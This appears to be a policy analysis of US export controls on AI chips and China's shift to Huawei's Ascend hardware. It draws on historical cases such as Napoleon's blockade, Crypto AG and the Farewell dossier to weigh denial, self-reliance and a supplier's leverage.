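The work of switching protects whichever platform developers already use, including Huawei's. DeepSeek has been adapting its models to Chinese chips since at least August 2025, when it released V3.1. *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (Goldman, 2025) describes V3.1 as optimised for those chips. Shan and colleagues think Huawei's Ascend also influenced V4's design. As developers tune more kernels and models to Huawei's hardware, they will have more to redo if they return to Nvidia.

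DeepSeek's next model, V5, should be an important test. The company reportedly plans to train it mainly on Ascend 950s in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). The report comes from unnamed industry sources in a Chinese newspaper (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026), and after R2 it would be unwise to treat the plan as settled. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's stack by 2027 or 2028.

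Epoch AI judges that Huawei's CANN is years behind Nvidia's CUDA but describes how it could catch up. Leading developers push chips to their limits and find faults in the software. The chipmaker fixes those faults and learns what the next models will need, which makes its platform more attractive to other developers. Nvidia built much of its lead this way. When export controls push a Chinese developer onto Ascend chips, Huawei gets feedback that Nvidia would otherwise have received.

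Geopolitical Monitor argues that CANN, which Huawei began to open-source in 2025, could also change engineers' habits. The statistical evidence for a wider shift is suggestive at best. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that around major American policy announcements, developers made 0.143 more copies a week of each Chinese-linked open-source language-model project, or about one every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 more for American-linked ones. Much of this software also runs on Nvidia's chips, so the increase does not necessarily mean that developers were leaving CUDA.

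Huawei's hold on developers still looks weak. Epoch AI observes that Chinese labs choose Nvidia's hardware when they can get it, and DeepSeek maintains code for both Nvidia's and Huawei's platforms. TileLang makes it easier to leave Nvidia, but it should also make it easier to go back. China Telecom would have more to rewrite if it switched to Nvidia, because it trains with both Huawei's chips and its framework.

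Lock-in to Huawei would hurt its Chinese competitors too, because a developer who has spent three years making Huawei's Ascend chips work has little reason to start again with Cambricon's. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute cited by Chen, complains that chipmakers' software remains relatively closed and that companies find it expensive to move models between platforms.

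## Does denial cause self-reliance or only hasten it?

Denial mostly hastens self-reliance that a government already wants, though it can slow progress at the same time. China set out to build its own chip industry years before the main American controls, but its companies kept preferring foreign chips and tools until they feared losing them. The controls on finished chips gave Chinese chipmakers customers, but those on tools and memory made it harder to supply them. Nobody knows how much of China's progress would have happened without the controls, and studies of their effect on Chinese companies have produced conflicting results.

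### China's plans before the controls

China created a national chip fund in 2014 and followed it in 2015 with Made in China 2025, a plan for advanced manufacturing. CSIS estimates that China has since spent about $150 billion of public money on chips, nearly three times what the American CHIPS Act of 2022 authorised. The government wanted Chinese factories to supply 70% of the chips used in China by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30%.

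These dates show that China wanted self-reliance before the American controls, but not that it would have achieved it without them. CSIS attributes the disappointing results to customers, most of whom had preferred foreign chips because they were better, despite decades of government pressure to buy Chinese ones. Chinese toolmakers had the same trouble. Their share of the home market stayed low until 2021, then rose quickly once the broad controls began.

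The fear of being cut off can explain only part of this. Broad controls had been in place for three years before the 2025 deadline, yet China still missed its chip target by a wide margin. Toolmakers' share also barely moved for three years after the ZTE case of 2018. Factories may need a long time to test new tools, or their managers may have thought they would not be cut off as ZTE was.

### When a company buys at home

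A simple rule captures the company's choice. It should buy at home when

chance of a cut-off × loss from a cut-off > extra cost of buying at home

Suppose a company can buy foreign chips for 100, or Chinese chips that do the same work for 130. If it buys foreign chips and is then cut off, delayed products and lost customers will cost it 200. It should therefore pay the extra 30 for Chinese chips if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 30/200, or 15%.

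If the company puts the chance at only 2%, the expected loss is 4, and the government would have to pay 26 of the extra 30 to change the company's mind. China's planners were in roughly this position before 2018, when they had plenty of money but few willing customers. An American threat that raises the chance to 20% changes the company's mind at no cost to Beijing.

A threat can also have lasting effects. Once many companies buy Chinese chips, the chipmakers can fix faults and spread their costs over more sales. If the extra cost falls from 30 to 10, the company should keep buying at home as long as the chance of a cut-off is above 5%. Washington could then relax its controls without winning the customer back.

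But a company that expects trouble can also stockpile. If a stockpile would halve its loss to 100, the threshold doubles to 30%. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory and tools, so a threat may first cause a rush of foreign purchases.

The decision rule also helps explain why Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance turned towards Chinese chips so soon after the American restrictions of November 2026. Chinese chips can hardly have improved much in three weeks, but access to Nvidia chips had become much less certain.

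### A theory of coercion

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) extend this reasoning to whole countries in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. In their model, one powerful country, the hegemon, controls a valuable input. Their main example is financial services, but they mean the argument to cover any industry with large economies of scale. Other countries can buy the input from the hegemon or make their own version. The hegemon's version improves as more of the world uses it, while each country's own version improves only with use at home.

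Events happen in a fixed order. Governments first choose taxes and subsidies, which they cannot change later. The hegemon then tells each foreign company to make a concession or lose access. Finally, companies decide whether to accept, and produce their goods. A company accepts if

V − T ≥ V₀

where V is its profit with the hegemon's product, T is the cost of the concession, and V₀ is its profit without the product. Suppose V is 100 and V₀ is 60. The hegemon can demand a concession worth 40, which leaves the company with 60 whether it accepts or not.

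The company's government can therefore help it only by raising the 60 it would get from the home product. Every purchase from the hegemon takes a customer away from the home industry, which makes the home product worse and lowers the 60. So the government's best policy is to keep the hegemon's product out altogether. When every government does this, the world splits into separate markets and the hegemon loses its power. Every country is then worse off than if the hegemon had been unable to coerce anyone.

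The model also helps separate causing self-reliance from hastening it. In it, the government subsidises home industry at the same rate whether or not a hegemon exists, because each company ignores the benefits its purchases bring to other users. Coercion leads the government to ban the foreign product as well. China's record looks similar. It set up a chip fund in 2014 and began trying to keep out Nvidia's chips in 2025.

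Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation depends on stark assumptions: the hegemon takes the whole gain from trade, nothing restrains it, and every country has some home-made alternative. In their more general model, countries move away from the hegemon but don't necessarily cut all ties. The model also leaves out how many years a country needs to build an alternative, which matters most for chips. And it describes coercion, in which the hegemon will sell if it gets what it wants. Under pure denial, no concession would persuade the hegemon to sell, so companies get only V₀ from the start.

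In the model, if the hegemon can commit to taking only a small share of the gain, other countries keep buying and everyone is better off, including the hegemon. The hegemon's power also grows disproportionately as it approaches full control of an input, so supplying 95% of it gives much more power than supplying 85%. For one choice of the model's parameters, a company that loses access keeps a share of its profit equal to the square root of the share of the input it was already buying at home. With 5% from home suppliers it would keep 22% of its profit, and with 15% it would keep 39%. A country can therefore escape much of the pressure long before it is self-reliant. This doesn't work for EUV machines, because a country denied them has no working home supplier to start from.

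Companies may also give in to a hegemon's demands more easily than their own government would like. In a follow-up, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger point out that a hegemon can exploit the gap between what a company loses by making a concession and what the hegemon gains from it. This gives a government a reason to want self-reliance before its companies do.

### French cotton under Napoleon

The best evidence that a trade disruption can create an industry comes from the Napoleonic Wars. In 1806 Napoleon banned British goods from the European continent. Smugglers got around the ban, but they had to take long detours, which raised the cost of shipping goods to northern France much more than to southern France. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used this accidental difference to study mechanised cotton spinning, the high technology of its day.

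Juhász reconstructed the trade routes from shipping news and measured each French district's effective distance from London, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. The average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. Juhász also found that the number of spindles in 88 districts rose from 380,000 in 1803 to about 1.4 million in 1812. Growth was most striking along the English Channel, while some districts near Spain lost their mills. The difference in capacity gained between a district at the 75th percentile of the increase in distance and one at the 25th was about equal to the average district's total capacity in 1812, with the former gaining more.

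Wool spinning and leather tanning, which traded less with Britain and had no new machines, did not shift in the same way, which suggests that northern France was not simply doing better for other reasons. The result also held when Juhász accounted for rivers, coal, nearby cities and literacy.

The advantage grew after the wars. For every extra spindle a district had in 1812 because of the blockade, it had about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. If the blockade had only hastened mechanisation in the north, the south should have caught up. But the wider benefits faded. Juhász (2018), the published version, finds that the favoured districts had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

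This comparison shows where the industry grew, but it is less informative about how much France gained overall, since some northern mills may have replaced southern ones. France also kept tariffs on British cotton after the wars, so protection never fully ended. French cotton exports did rise substantially, which suggests some mills had become competitive. But a spinning jenny, the early spinning machine, cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, and no chip-making machine is nearly as cheap or as easy to copy. Juhász told the American Economic Association (2017) that technology and skilled people now cross borders more easily, so a country today might catch up much faster without protection.

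Napoleon's blockade kept out a finished product, so it was more like Beijing's limits on Nvidia's chips than an American export control. Britain was the one denying technology, banning the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. France obtained blueprints and recruited British mechanics anyway, but in 1790 it had only about 900 spinning jennies, compared with 18,000 in Britain.

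French spinning grew slowly while Britain withheld its machines but sold its yarn. It grew quickly once British yarn became expensive, even though the ban on machines was still in force. This suggests that withholding tools slows a rival's industry, but withholding the finished product protects its manufacturers from competition. The United States has withheld both tools and finished products from China.

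### Rare earths and invention without independence

China's 2010 restrictions on rare earth exports are a more recent test, in which China did the denying. Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts, for example in magnets and catalysts. China mined 98% of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72%, and prices eventually rose by a factor of 10 to 45, depending on the metal. It lifted the quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

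Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, compared industries by how much rare earth they needed and how hard it was to replace. Outside China, the more exposed industries patented more ways to use less of the metals or do without them. NDTV, covering an earlier version of the study, reported that the most exposed industries had a 7.4% larger stock of such patents. Relative to the average industry outside China, one that was a standard deviation more exposed also gained 0.35 percentage points in annual export growth between 2002–2009 and 2010–2018.

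The restrictions seem to have helped some of the foreign industries that depended on Chinese supplies. Using a model of world trade, Alfaro and colleagues estimated that other countries would have suffered considerable losses without the new inventions, and that the inventions almost eliminated those losses.

But these countries did not become self-reliant. New mines took years to open. The main American one, at Mountain Pass in California, soon closed when its owner went bankrupt, and reopened only in 2018. China kept about 90% of the world's processing and was able to restrict exports again in April 2025. The foreign companies had learned to use less of the Chinese product, but had not found another source for most of it. Patents and exports, which economists can count most easily, had both improved, but the countries still depended on China.

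Chinese AI developers have reacted to chip controls in a similar way. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models, relative to other AI research. The timing is consistent with the controls causing this shift, although developers have good reason to save computing power under any policy. More efficient models ease a chip shortage but don't help anyone manufacture chips.

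### Chinese companies under American controls

The most favourable evidence for the view that denial stimulates Chinese innovation comes from a 2007 American rule that restricted exports with possible military uses. The government proposed to control 77 categories of physical goods, then dropped 18 after a review. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported goods in the 59 controlled categories with companies that had imported goods only in the 18 dropped ones.

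The affected companies' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the comparison group, and their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4%. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. But their sales were slightly lower, so by 2013, when the data end, the extra research had not made up for what they had lost.

Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods reacted even more. Their patent applications in the restricted technologies rose by 361%, but from a low base, so the increase comes to about one extra application a year for every 14 suppliers. Liu and colleagues also had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule, which would have missed any that had failed by then.

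The comparison is imperfect. Officials dropped the 18 categories partly because they mattered less to the military or were available from other countries, so the companies buying them may have differed too. When Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely, patents still rose, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

Cao, de Nicola and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the Entity List in *Technological Decoupling?* (2024). They compared 182 Chinese companies on the list with similar companies that were not on it, and found that being listed reduced both the number and the quality of companies' patents. The entire fall came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Losing these collaborators seems to have hindered their innovation more than losing American parts encouraged it.

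Other studies of the Entity List have conflicting results. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in research spending among listed companies between 2015 and 2022. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that the intensity of research investment rose by 16.58% a year after listing, partly because of government subsidies. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* also found more research and patents, mainly among companies with strong competitors or high costs. Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, found that controls damaged innovation at first but pushed companies to do more of their own research in the long run.

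Some of these disagreements may come from how research is measured. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of sales, so it can rise simply because a company has lost customers. Washington also tends to list companies that Beijing considers important and might have subsidised anyway. Yu and colleagues' sequence of early harm followed by later effort could reconcile some of the results, but their data end in 2017, before Washington listed most of the companies that matter now.

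The results are most consistent for suppliers. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones, much as Liu and colleagues found among suppliers of controlled goods. This makes sense because a supplier gains customers when a foreign competitor leaves, whereas those customers lose something they needed.

None of these studies can show whether China as a whole became more self-reliant than it would have been without the controls, because they compare more exposed Chinese companies with less exposed ones. They would miss a change that affected every company, such as a general move to domestic suppliers out of nervousness. Patents are also weak evidence of whether a factory can make a chip cheaply and reliably. Six years of extra research looks the same whether a company has started something new or only started it early. Juhász could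 follow French cotton for most of a century, which nobody can yet do for Chinese chips.

### Why China can go further than the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union copied IBM's computers after two decades of technology denial, so denial does not always produce a strong independent industry. China differs from the Soviet Union in several important ways.

China's market is large enough to support several companies' attempts to develop AI chips. A new chip costs a great deal to design, so its maker has to spread that cost over many sales. According to CSIS, at least nine Chinese companies have sold or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips each. No Soviet computer maker had a market that large. Nine chip designers may be too many, though, when they compete for the same scarce memory and factory space.

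Chinese electronics companies also export, so they have had to satisfy foreign buyers who could go elsewhere, while Soviet computer makers had captive customers. Galeev and Sastry consider this one of the most important differences between the two countries, along with access to skilled people. A few foreigners helped the Soviet industry, notably the American engineers Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, but they were exceptions. China has recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC, and graduates from universities around the world. Cao and colleagues found that companies with American collaborators lost the most, which suggests that China can also be hurt through its access to skilled people.

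Private companies matter because the decision rule assumes a buyer that bears the cost of a cut-off and profits from avoiding it. A Soviet factory manager had a production target to meet and little reason to care about that cost or profit. Liu and colleagues found that private companies accounted for most of the Chinese response to the 2007 rule, but their sample had too few state-owned companies to support a firm conclusion about them. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found a stronger response among state-owned companies, perhaps because subsidies played a larger part. China also has the Soviet problem of waste. Galeev and Sastry report that Chinese companies and local governments have stockpiled AI chips inefficiently.

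China can retaliate, which the Soviet Union could hardly do. The Institute for Progress (IFP) thinks China is probably using its rare-earth controls partly to gain leverage in trade talks and to respond to American restrictions. Retaliation could help or hurt self-reliance. If it persuades Washington to keep allowing sales, Chinese factories can use foreign tools for longer, but Chinese companies also have less fear of being cut off and so less reason to buy from domestic suppliers.

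The Soviet Union faced an embargo from the start of the computer age, while China spent decades in the chip industry before export controls shut it out. China's factories are full of foreign machines, and thousands of its people know how to run them. This gives China a much better starting point for self-reliance than the Soviet Union had, but also more foreign technology to replace.

### Two readings of the chip record

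Chinese planners had paid for factories for years, but CSIS argues that it took the controls to bring those factories customers, by making foreign supplies look unreliable. Beijing then reinforced the change in 2024, when it reportedly told telephone companies to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Chinese chipmakers have also been redesigning their factories to avoid American tools. American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales in China were still growing, but much more slowly because of this.

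On the other reading, the controls mainly slowed a push that was already under way. Evidence from older kinds of chip supports this view. Between 2014 and 2025, Chinese capacity for making them grew four times as fast as world demand, and China now has about half of the world's capacity. Most of this period came before the broad controls, and foreign tools for older chips remained fairly easy to buy. China evidently built a very large industry without being denied much. It is furthest behind in advanced chips, where denial has been strictest.

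CSIS also cites a 9.8% fall in China's chip output in 2022 as an early effect of the controls. This is weak evidence for the second reading, because the broad controls began only in October and could hardly have caused most of a full-year fall.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the industry. Controls on finished chips raised demand for Chinese ones, much as the blockade raised demand for French yarn. Controls on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory limited how many good chips Chinese companies could make. The controls probably helped Chinese toolmakers win sales sooner than they otherwise would have. They may well have delayed self-reliance in the most advanced chips, since China would now have better factories if it had EUV machines. But without the controls, China would still depend on ASML for those machines, and its chipmakers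 would have had a harder time winning customers from Nvidia.

The protection Chinese chipmakers get depends on what Washington allows Nvidia to sell in China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the American rules left a 23.6-fold performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips, which the recent policy change could shrink to 3.54-fold. Huawei can compete much more easily when Nvidia can sell only the weaker chips. If both governments had let the H200 into China freely for a few years, Chinese companies' choices would have shown how far their new loyalty to Chinese chips depended on denial, but Beijing held most of the H200s back.

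## What does a supplier lose when a rival stops depending on it?

A supplier loses some of its knowledge of what the rival is doing, and much of its power to hurt the rival by refusing to sell. The loss of knowledge is easy to exaggerate, because the rivals a supplier most wants to watch are often the most careful about what they buy from it. The loss of power is clearer, but a supplier can also lose that power by refusing to sell. For AI, the United States loses most when Chinese companies stop renting Nvidia chips abroad, because rented chips are easier to watch and switch off than chips that have been sold.

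### Watching and cutting off

Many global networks have a few hubs that almost everyone uses. Banks around the world send each other payment instructions through a single messaging service, SWIFT, because nearly all other banks already use it. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that companies create such hubs to save money, and that governments with authority over the hubs can then use them against other countries.

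Farrell and Newman describe two ways a government can exploit a hub in an economic network. The first is the panopticon effect, in which the government collects information that passes through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. In an earlier age of globalisation, Britain was the centre of world trade, finance and insurance, so its military planners could see where strategic goods were going. The second is the chokepoint effect, in which a government stops others from using the hub or punishes them for using it.

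A government may be able to watch a network's users without being able to cut them off, or the reverse. It needs legal authority over the network's hub, and domestic laws and agencies that allow it to use that authority. Farrell and Newman expect the United States and its allies to be able to watch and cut off users of SWIFT, as long as they agree. On the internet, the United States can collect information without its allies' consent, but it lacks the domestic institutions to demand that other countries be cut off.

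Washington has both powers over AI chips. American law covers Nvidia directly and TSMC through the foreign direct product rule, and the government learns of a sale from the licence application and can refuse it. Farrell and Newman think that hubs are hard to displace in the short to medium term because many users would have to be persuaded to move to a rival hub together, which is partly why CUDA is hard to leave. But a government can order its companies to move at the same time, and Beijing has gone some way towards that by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips.

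### Crypto AG and its absent customers

The best-documented case of spying on customers through the equipment they buy is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it. Miller (2020), in *'The intelligence coup of the century'*, draws on a classified CIA history and reports that from 1970 the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), along with their German partners, controlled nearly everything the company did. The agencies weakened the machines' algorithms so that they could easily read customers' messages.

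At times, including in the 1980s, Crypto's machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The agencies followed Iran's leaders during the 1979 hostage crisis and passed information about Argentina's forces to Britain during the Falklands War. The Germans left in the early 1990s, but the CIA continued until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary committee later found, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), that Switzerland's own foreign intelligence service had known about the ownership since 1993 and had itself used the weakness without telling the responsible minister.

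Crypto is a closer parallel to a chipmaker than SWIFT is, because it was a supplier whose products worked against their owners. Its customers' messages did not pass through the company, so it was not quite a hub in the sense that Farrell and Newman describe.

The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto's machines because they suspected its Western ties. American spies still learned a lot about them by reading what other governments wrote about dealing with Moscow and Beijing, but they learned the most about countries that trusted Crypto. As strong encryption spread online, customers no longer needed a specialist company, and the CIA lost this source of intelligence even though no rival had set out to replace Crypto.

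### ZTE gave in and Huawei adapted

The 2018 American ban on ZTE shows how powerful a chokepoint can be, since the company accepted Washington's terms within months. Losing access to TSMC in 2020 also hurt Huawei badly, but *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts that Huawei recovered, arguably stronger than before, by relying on its own inventions, selling a wider range of products and developing its own operating system.

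"Arguably stronger" is a generous description of Huawei's position in chips, since its latest AI chips are weaker than the ones it made with TSMC's dies. But Huawei is certainly harder to threaten. Washington can still make it harder for Huawei to get foreign memory or packaging machines, but it can't cut off Huawei's access to TSMC a second time. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that time is the greatest problem for anyone who controls a chokepoint, because the target finds ways around the restrictions while the countries enforcing them grow less united.

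Clayton and colleagues' model of coercion gives a rough idea of how much leverage a supplier can lose. In the example described earlier, a company that buys 5% of an input at home would lose 78% of its profit if foreign supplies were cut off, while one that buys 50% at home would lose 29%. China's AI chip market resembled the first case when Nvidia had 95% of it, and now resembles the second, with Chinese suppliers holding about half. The example treats Chinese chips as a fair substitute, but they are a poor one for a company training a leading model, so these figures understate Washington's leverage over that company.

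### Farewell: reading a rival's shopping list

A country's purchases and thefts also reveal what it cannot make. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated stolen technology, began passing documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. Gus Weiss, who worked for the US National Security Council and had led the study behind the 1974 rules on selling computers to the Soviets, describes the documents in *Duping the Soviets*. He puts the total at 4,000 and says they named more than 200 officers of Line X, the part of the KGB that collected Western technology, and listed the technology it had obtained and what it still wanted.

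The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) explains how the Soviets drew up such lists. Designers in 12 industries asked for Western equipment or documents, and a commission in charge of weapons production chose what to pursue and set a budget for each item. It had about half a billion roubles a year to spend. Requests included technical documents on particular models of the IBM 370, for use in the Ryad programme, and a memory device for cruise missiles. Some entries named the person who had the item.

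In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and its collectors met about a third of them each year. Weiss puts Line X's success rate much higher, at two-thirds to three-quarters. The two figures are compatible if unmet requests stayed on the list, because meeting a third of those remaining each year would fill about 70% within three years.

This excellent view of Soviet weaknesses came from a spy, and trade had revealed much less. American companies sold to the Soviets and showed them round their factories throughout the 1970s. Yet when Weiss and a few colleagues warned of an organised campaign, intelligence officials replied that they had no evidence of one. The visitors were learning more than their hosts. One guest at Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

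But Soviet dependence made Vetrov's information more useful. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the CIA's director, that the agency supply Line X with goods that would pass inspection and fail later. By Weiss's account, doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and false plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Weiss was in a position to know, but some caution is sensible because he was describing the success of his own idea.

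The most famous part of the story is much less certain. Thomas Reed, who had also worked for the National Security Council, wrote in a 2004 memoir that the CIA had planted faulty control software that caused a huge pipeline explosion in Siberia in 1982. Weiss mentions the turbines but no explosion. In *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB's office in the region, told The Moscow Times that a pipeline there did explode that April, because builders had laid it badly. He said nobody was hurt and workers repaired it in a day.

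The dates also cast doubt on Reed's account. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) quotes him as saying that the software ran normally for four or five months before it failed. Weiss met Casey only in January, so software planted as a result could not have caused an explosion in April. Reed put his explosion in the summer, but Pchelintsev knew of none in the region that year except the one in April. Pchelintsev had the KGB's reputation to protect, but the scholar Thomas Rid, whom Oleson cites, also found no press reports from 1982 to support the story. Inside Story reports that experts thought it would have been almost impossible to hide such a trap in the simple software of the time. The explosion probably did not happen as Reed described it.

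Weiss thought the operation would work even if the Soviets discovered it, since they would then distrust everything Line X had collected. That distrust is useful when the target is stealing technology, but the same distrust among paying customers would ruin a company.

### What Chinese customers reveal about their AI

Sales figures are the simplest thing a supplier knows. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter, so outsiders know the value of its licensed sales to China. Nobody outside Huawei has such a figure for its Ascend chips, so Epoch AI had to estimate the number of chips from Huawei's memory supply.

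Suppliers also know who their customers are, at least officially. An exporter applying for a licence has to tell the US government who will receive the chips and how they will be used. This information is less reliable if the buyer diverts the chips, as American officials suspect Megaspeed of doing. Nvidia's accounts record smuggled chips as sales to another country, so a supplier may not see the full size of even a large market that depends on it.

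Cloud companies know much more because they keep the chips. Their bills record how many chips a customer used and for how long, which is enough to estimate the size of a training run. A customer that rents 20,000 H100s for 30 days can perform about 2 × 10^25 operations at typical efficiency, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The bills don't show what the customer trained, and a customer can split its work among several cloud companies. But they are better evidence than anyone outside China has about a model trained on Huawei's chips in a Chinese data centre, unless the developer publishes the details, as Meituan did.

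The US government does not automatically learn what a cloud company in Malaysia knows. The licences required by the November 2026 rule should change this. But the same rule is pushing Chinese companies towards Chinese chips, so the US government may learn more about a shrinking share of China's AI.

A supplier gains a different kind of knowledge from software and service. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reports and updates among the services the company offers with the customer's consent. These services mostly help Nvidia improve its products, and Huawei now gets some of that help instead.

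Together, these sources show a lot about how much computing power Chinese companies have and little about what they do with it. But inspectors checking compliance with an agreement that limits computing power would want to know the amount.

### The H20 and the fear of a hidden switch

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over possible backdoors in the H20, the weakened chip that Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia sell again. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked for an explanation and supporting documents. The regulator's reasons, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, were that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions and that American AI experts had supposedly revealed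 that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

Neither point shows that the H20 had these functions, but the first was true. Deutsche Welle reported that Senator Tom Cotton had proposed a law in May to require location checks in export-controlled AI chips.

Nvidia denied the accusation at once, and its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial in a blog post a few days later, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In the post, Nvidia argued that a hidden switch would help hackers and destroy trust in American technology. It compared this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The company did not object to software that the customer controls, and it has since introduced a program to help locate its chips.

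Nvidia was probably telling the truth when it said the H20 had no backdoor, since it could lose customers worldwide if one were found. But it is very hard to prove that a chip with billions of transistors contains nothing hidden. Crypto's customers had trusted their supplier too, and the CIA had doctored chips bound for the Soviet Union. Even a buyer who believes Nvidia about the H20 may worry that Congress will require something different in the next chip.

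This fear matters even to a company that has stockpiled chips. In the earlier example, a company without a stockpile should switch to Chinese chips once the chance of a cut-off reaches 15%, while a company with one can wait until it reaches 30%. If the supplier can switch off chips it has already sold, the stockpile gives no protection and the threshold falls back to 15%. American proposals for tracking or shut-off functions can therefore drive customers away before any chip has those functions. Location checks might cause less alarm if both governments had accepted them in a treaty.

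It is unclear how far Beijing believed its own accusation. It also wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, and a security scare was a convenient way to do so. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* attributes the cool reception for Nvidia and its competitor AMD to the government's wariness of American control over its supply. In 2026 Beijing still let some Nvidia H200 chips reach big internet companies, which it would hardly have done if it thought Washington could turn them off at a critical moment. Chinese companies seem to have worried much less than their government. Some kept buying banned Nvidia chips through smugglers, even though the manufacturer provided no support for them.

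### Paul Scharre's case for keeping China dependent

Three months after the broad controls of October 2022, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that they were a mistake. CNAS's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023) summarises his argument that, by cutting China off at once, the United States was giving up long-term leverage over Chinese AI and speeding up China's efforts to make its own chips. Scharre would have kept China dependent on American technology so that Washington could deny it the most important items when necessary. He thought the value of this power was growing exponentially.

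The pace of AI is one reason a supplier's leverage might grow. A country that is cut off keeps the chips it already has. But if leading developers double the computing power they use every six months, they will use 16 times as much in two years, and an old stock of chips will soon be inadequate. As AI requires more computing power, a country loses more when it can't buy the next generation of chips.

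A supplier can use its leverage without cutting anyone off, by attaching conditions to each sale, which answers the objection that leverage is worth little to a government that never uses it. The Soviet Union admitted computer inspectors in the 1970s because it wanted the computers. A threat to stop selling, by contrast, works only if the buyer believes it, and carrying it out encourages the buyer to leave for good, as it did with Huawei. Scharre's policy would have been much stronger with a list of conditions for sale and a promise to keep selling to buyers who met them. Washington's frequent reversals since 2025 would make such a promise hard to believe now.

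It is also possible that China would have stopped depending on American chips anyway. It had planned since 2014 to build its own chip industry and had seen what happened to ZTE and Huawei, so Scharre's advice may have come too late. But this applies more to the Chinese government than to Chinese companies, which kept buying almost all their AI chips from Nvidia until the controls. If the United States had kept allowing sales, the Chinese government would probably have had to force companies to switch, which would have badly hurt its own AI developers.

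The strongest objection is that chips sold now add to China's capabilities immediately. The roughly 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong in November 2026 have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei will make this year. If they could all work together, they would reach the EU's threshold in about 12 hours. A later embargo would stop new purchases, but China could keep using its existing chips for years.

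The choice therefore depends partly on when AI becomes most dangerous. If the critical period is the next two or three years, keeping chips out of China now matters more than leverage later. If it is ten years away, Scharre's argument is stronger, provided China stays dependent that long. So far, the controls have not destroyed American leverage as quickly as he feared. Four years after they began, the rule on remote access was still enough to delay Tencent's next model.

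Renting chips to Chinese companies avoids part of this trade-off, because the companies can't stockpile the chips. But they keep any models they have trained, even if an embargo later cuts off their access.

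## Does a denied country's technology spread to other countries?

Technology built under denial spreads when foreign buyers find it good enough and the seller offers terms they cannot get elsewhere. Few Soviet computers went beyond the Eastern bloc. China has sold satellites to several developing countries, often with a loan, and Huawei still supplies telephone networks in much of the world despite years of American pressure. Huawei's Ascend AI chips have barely spread abroad, and by early December 2026 no foreign government had publicly confirmed receiving a large Ascend system. Chinese AI models are popular in many countries, but they can run without Chinese chips.

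### Soviet computers found few buyers

The Soviet bloc's Ryad computers, which were copies of IBM's System/360, went mainly to the countries that made them. Galeev and Sastry found that Soviet computers rarely crossed borders even within the bloc, although East Germany sold Ryads to the Soviet Union. India was one of the few customers outside the bloc. The Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay, founded with Soviet help, received a Minsk computer in the 1960s and later a Ryad.

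The Soviet Union also had an unusual chance to sell computers in India after IBM left in 1978 because it would not share ownership of its Indian business. Indian start-ups and other Western companies took most of IBM's former customers, who had better choices than a Soviet copy of an old IBM design.

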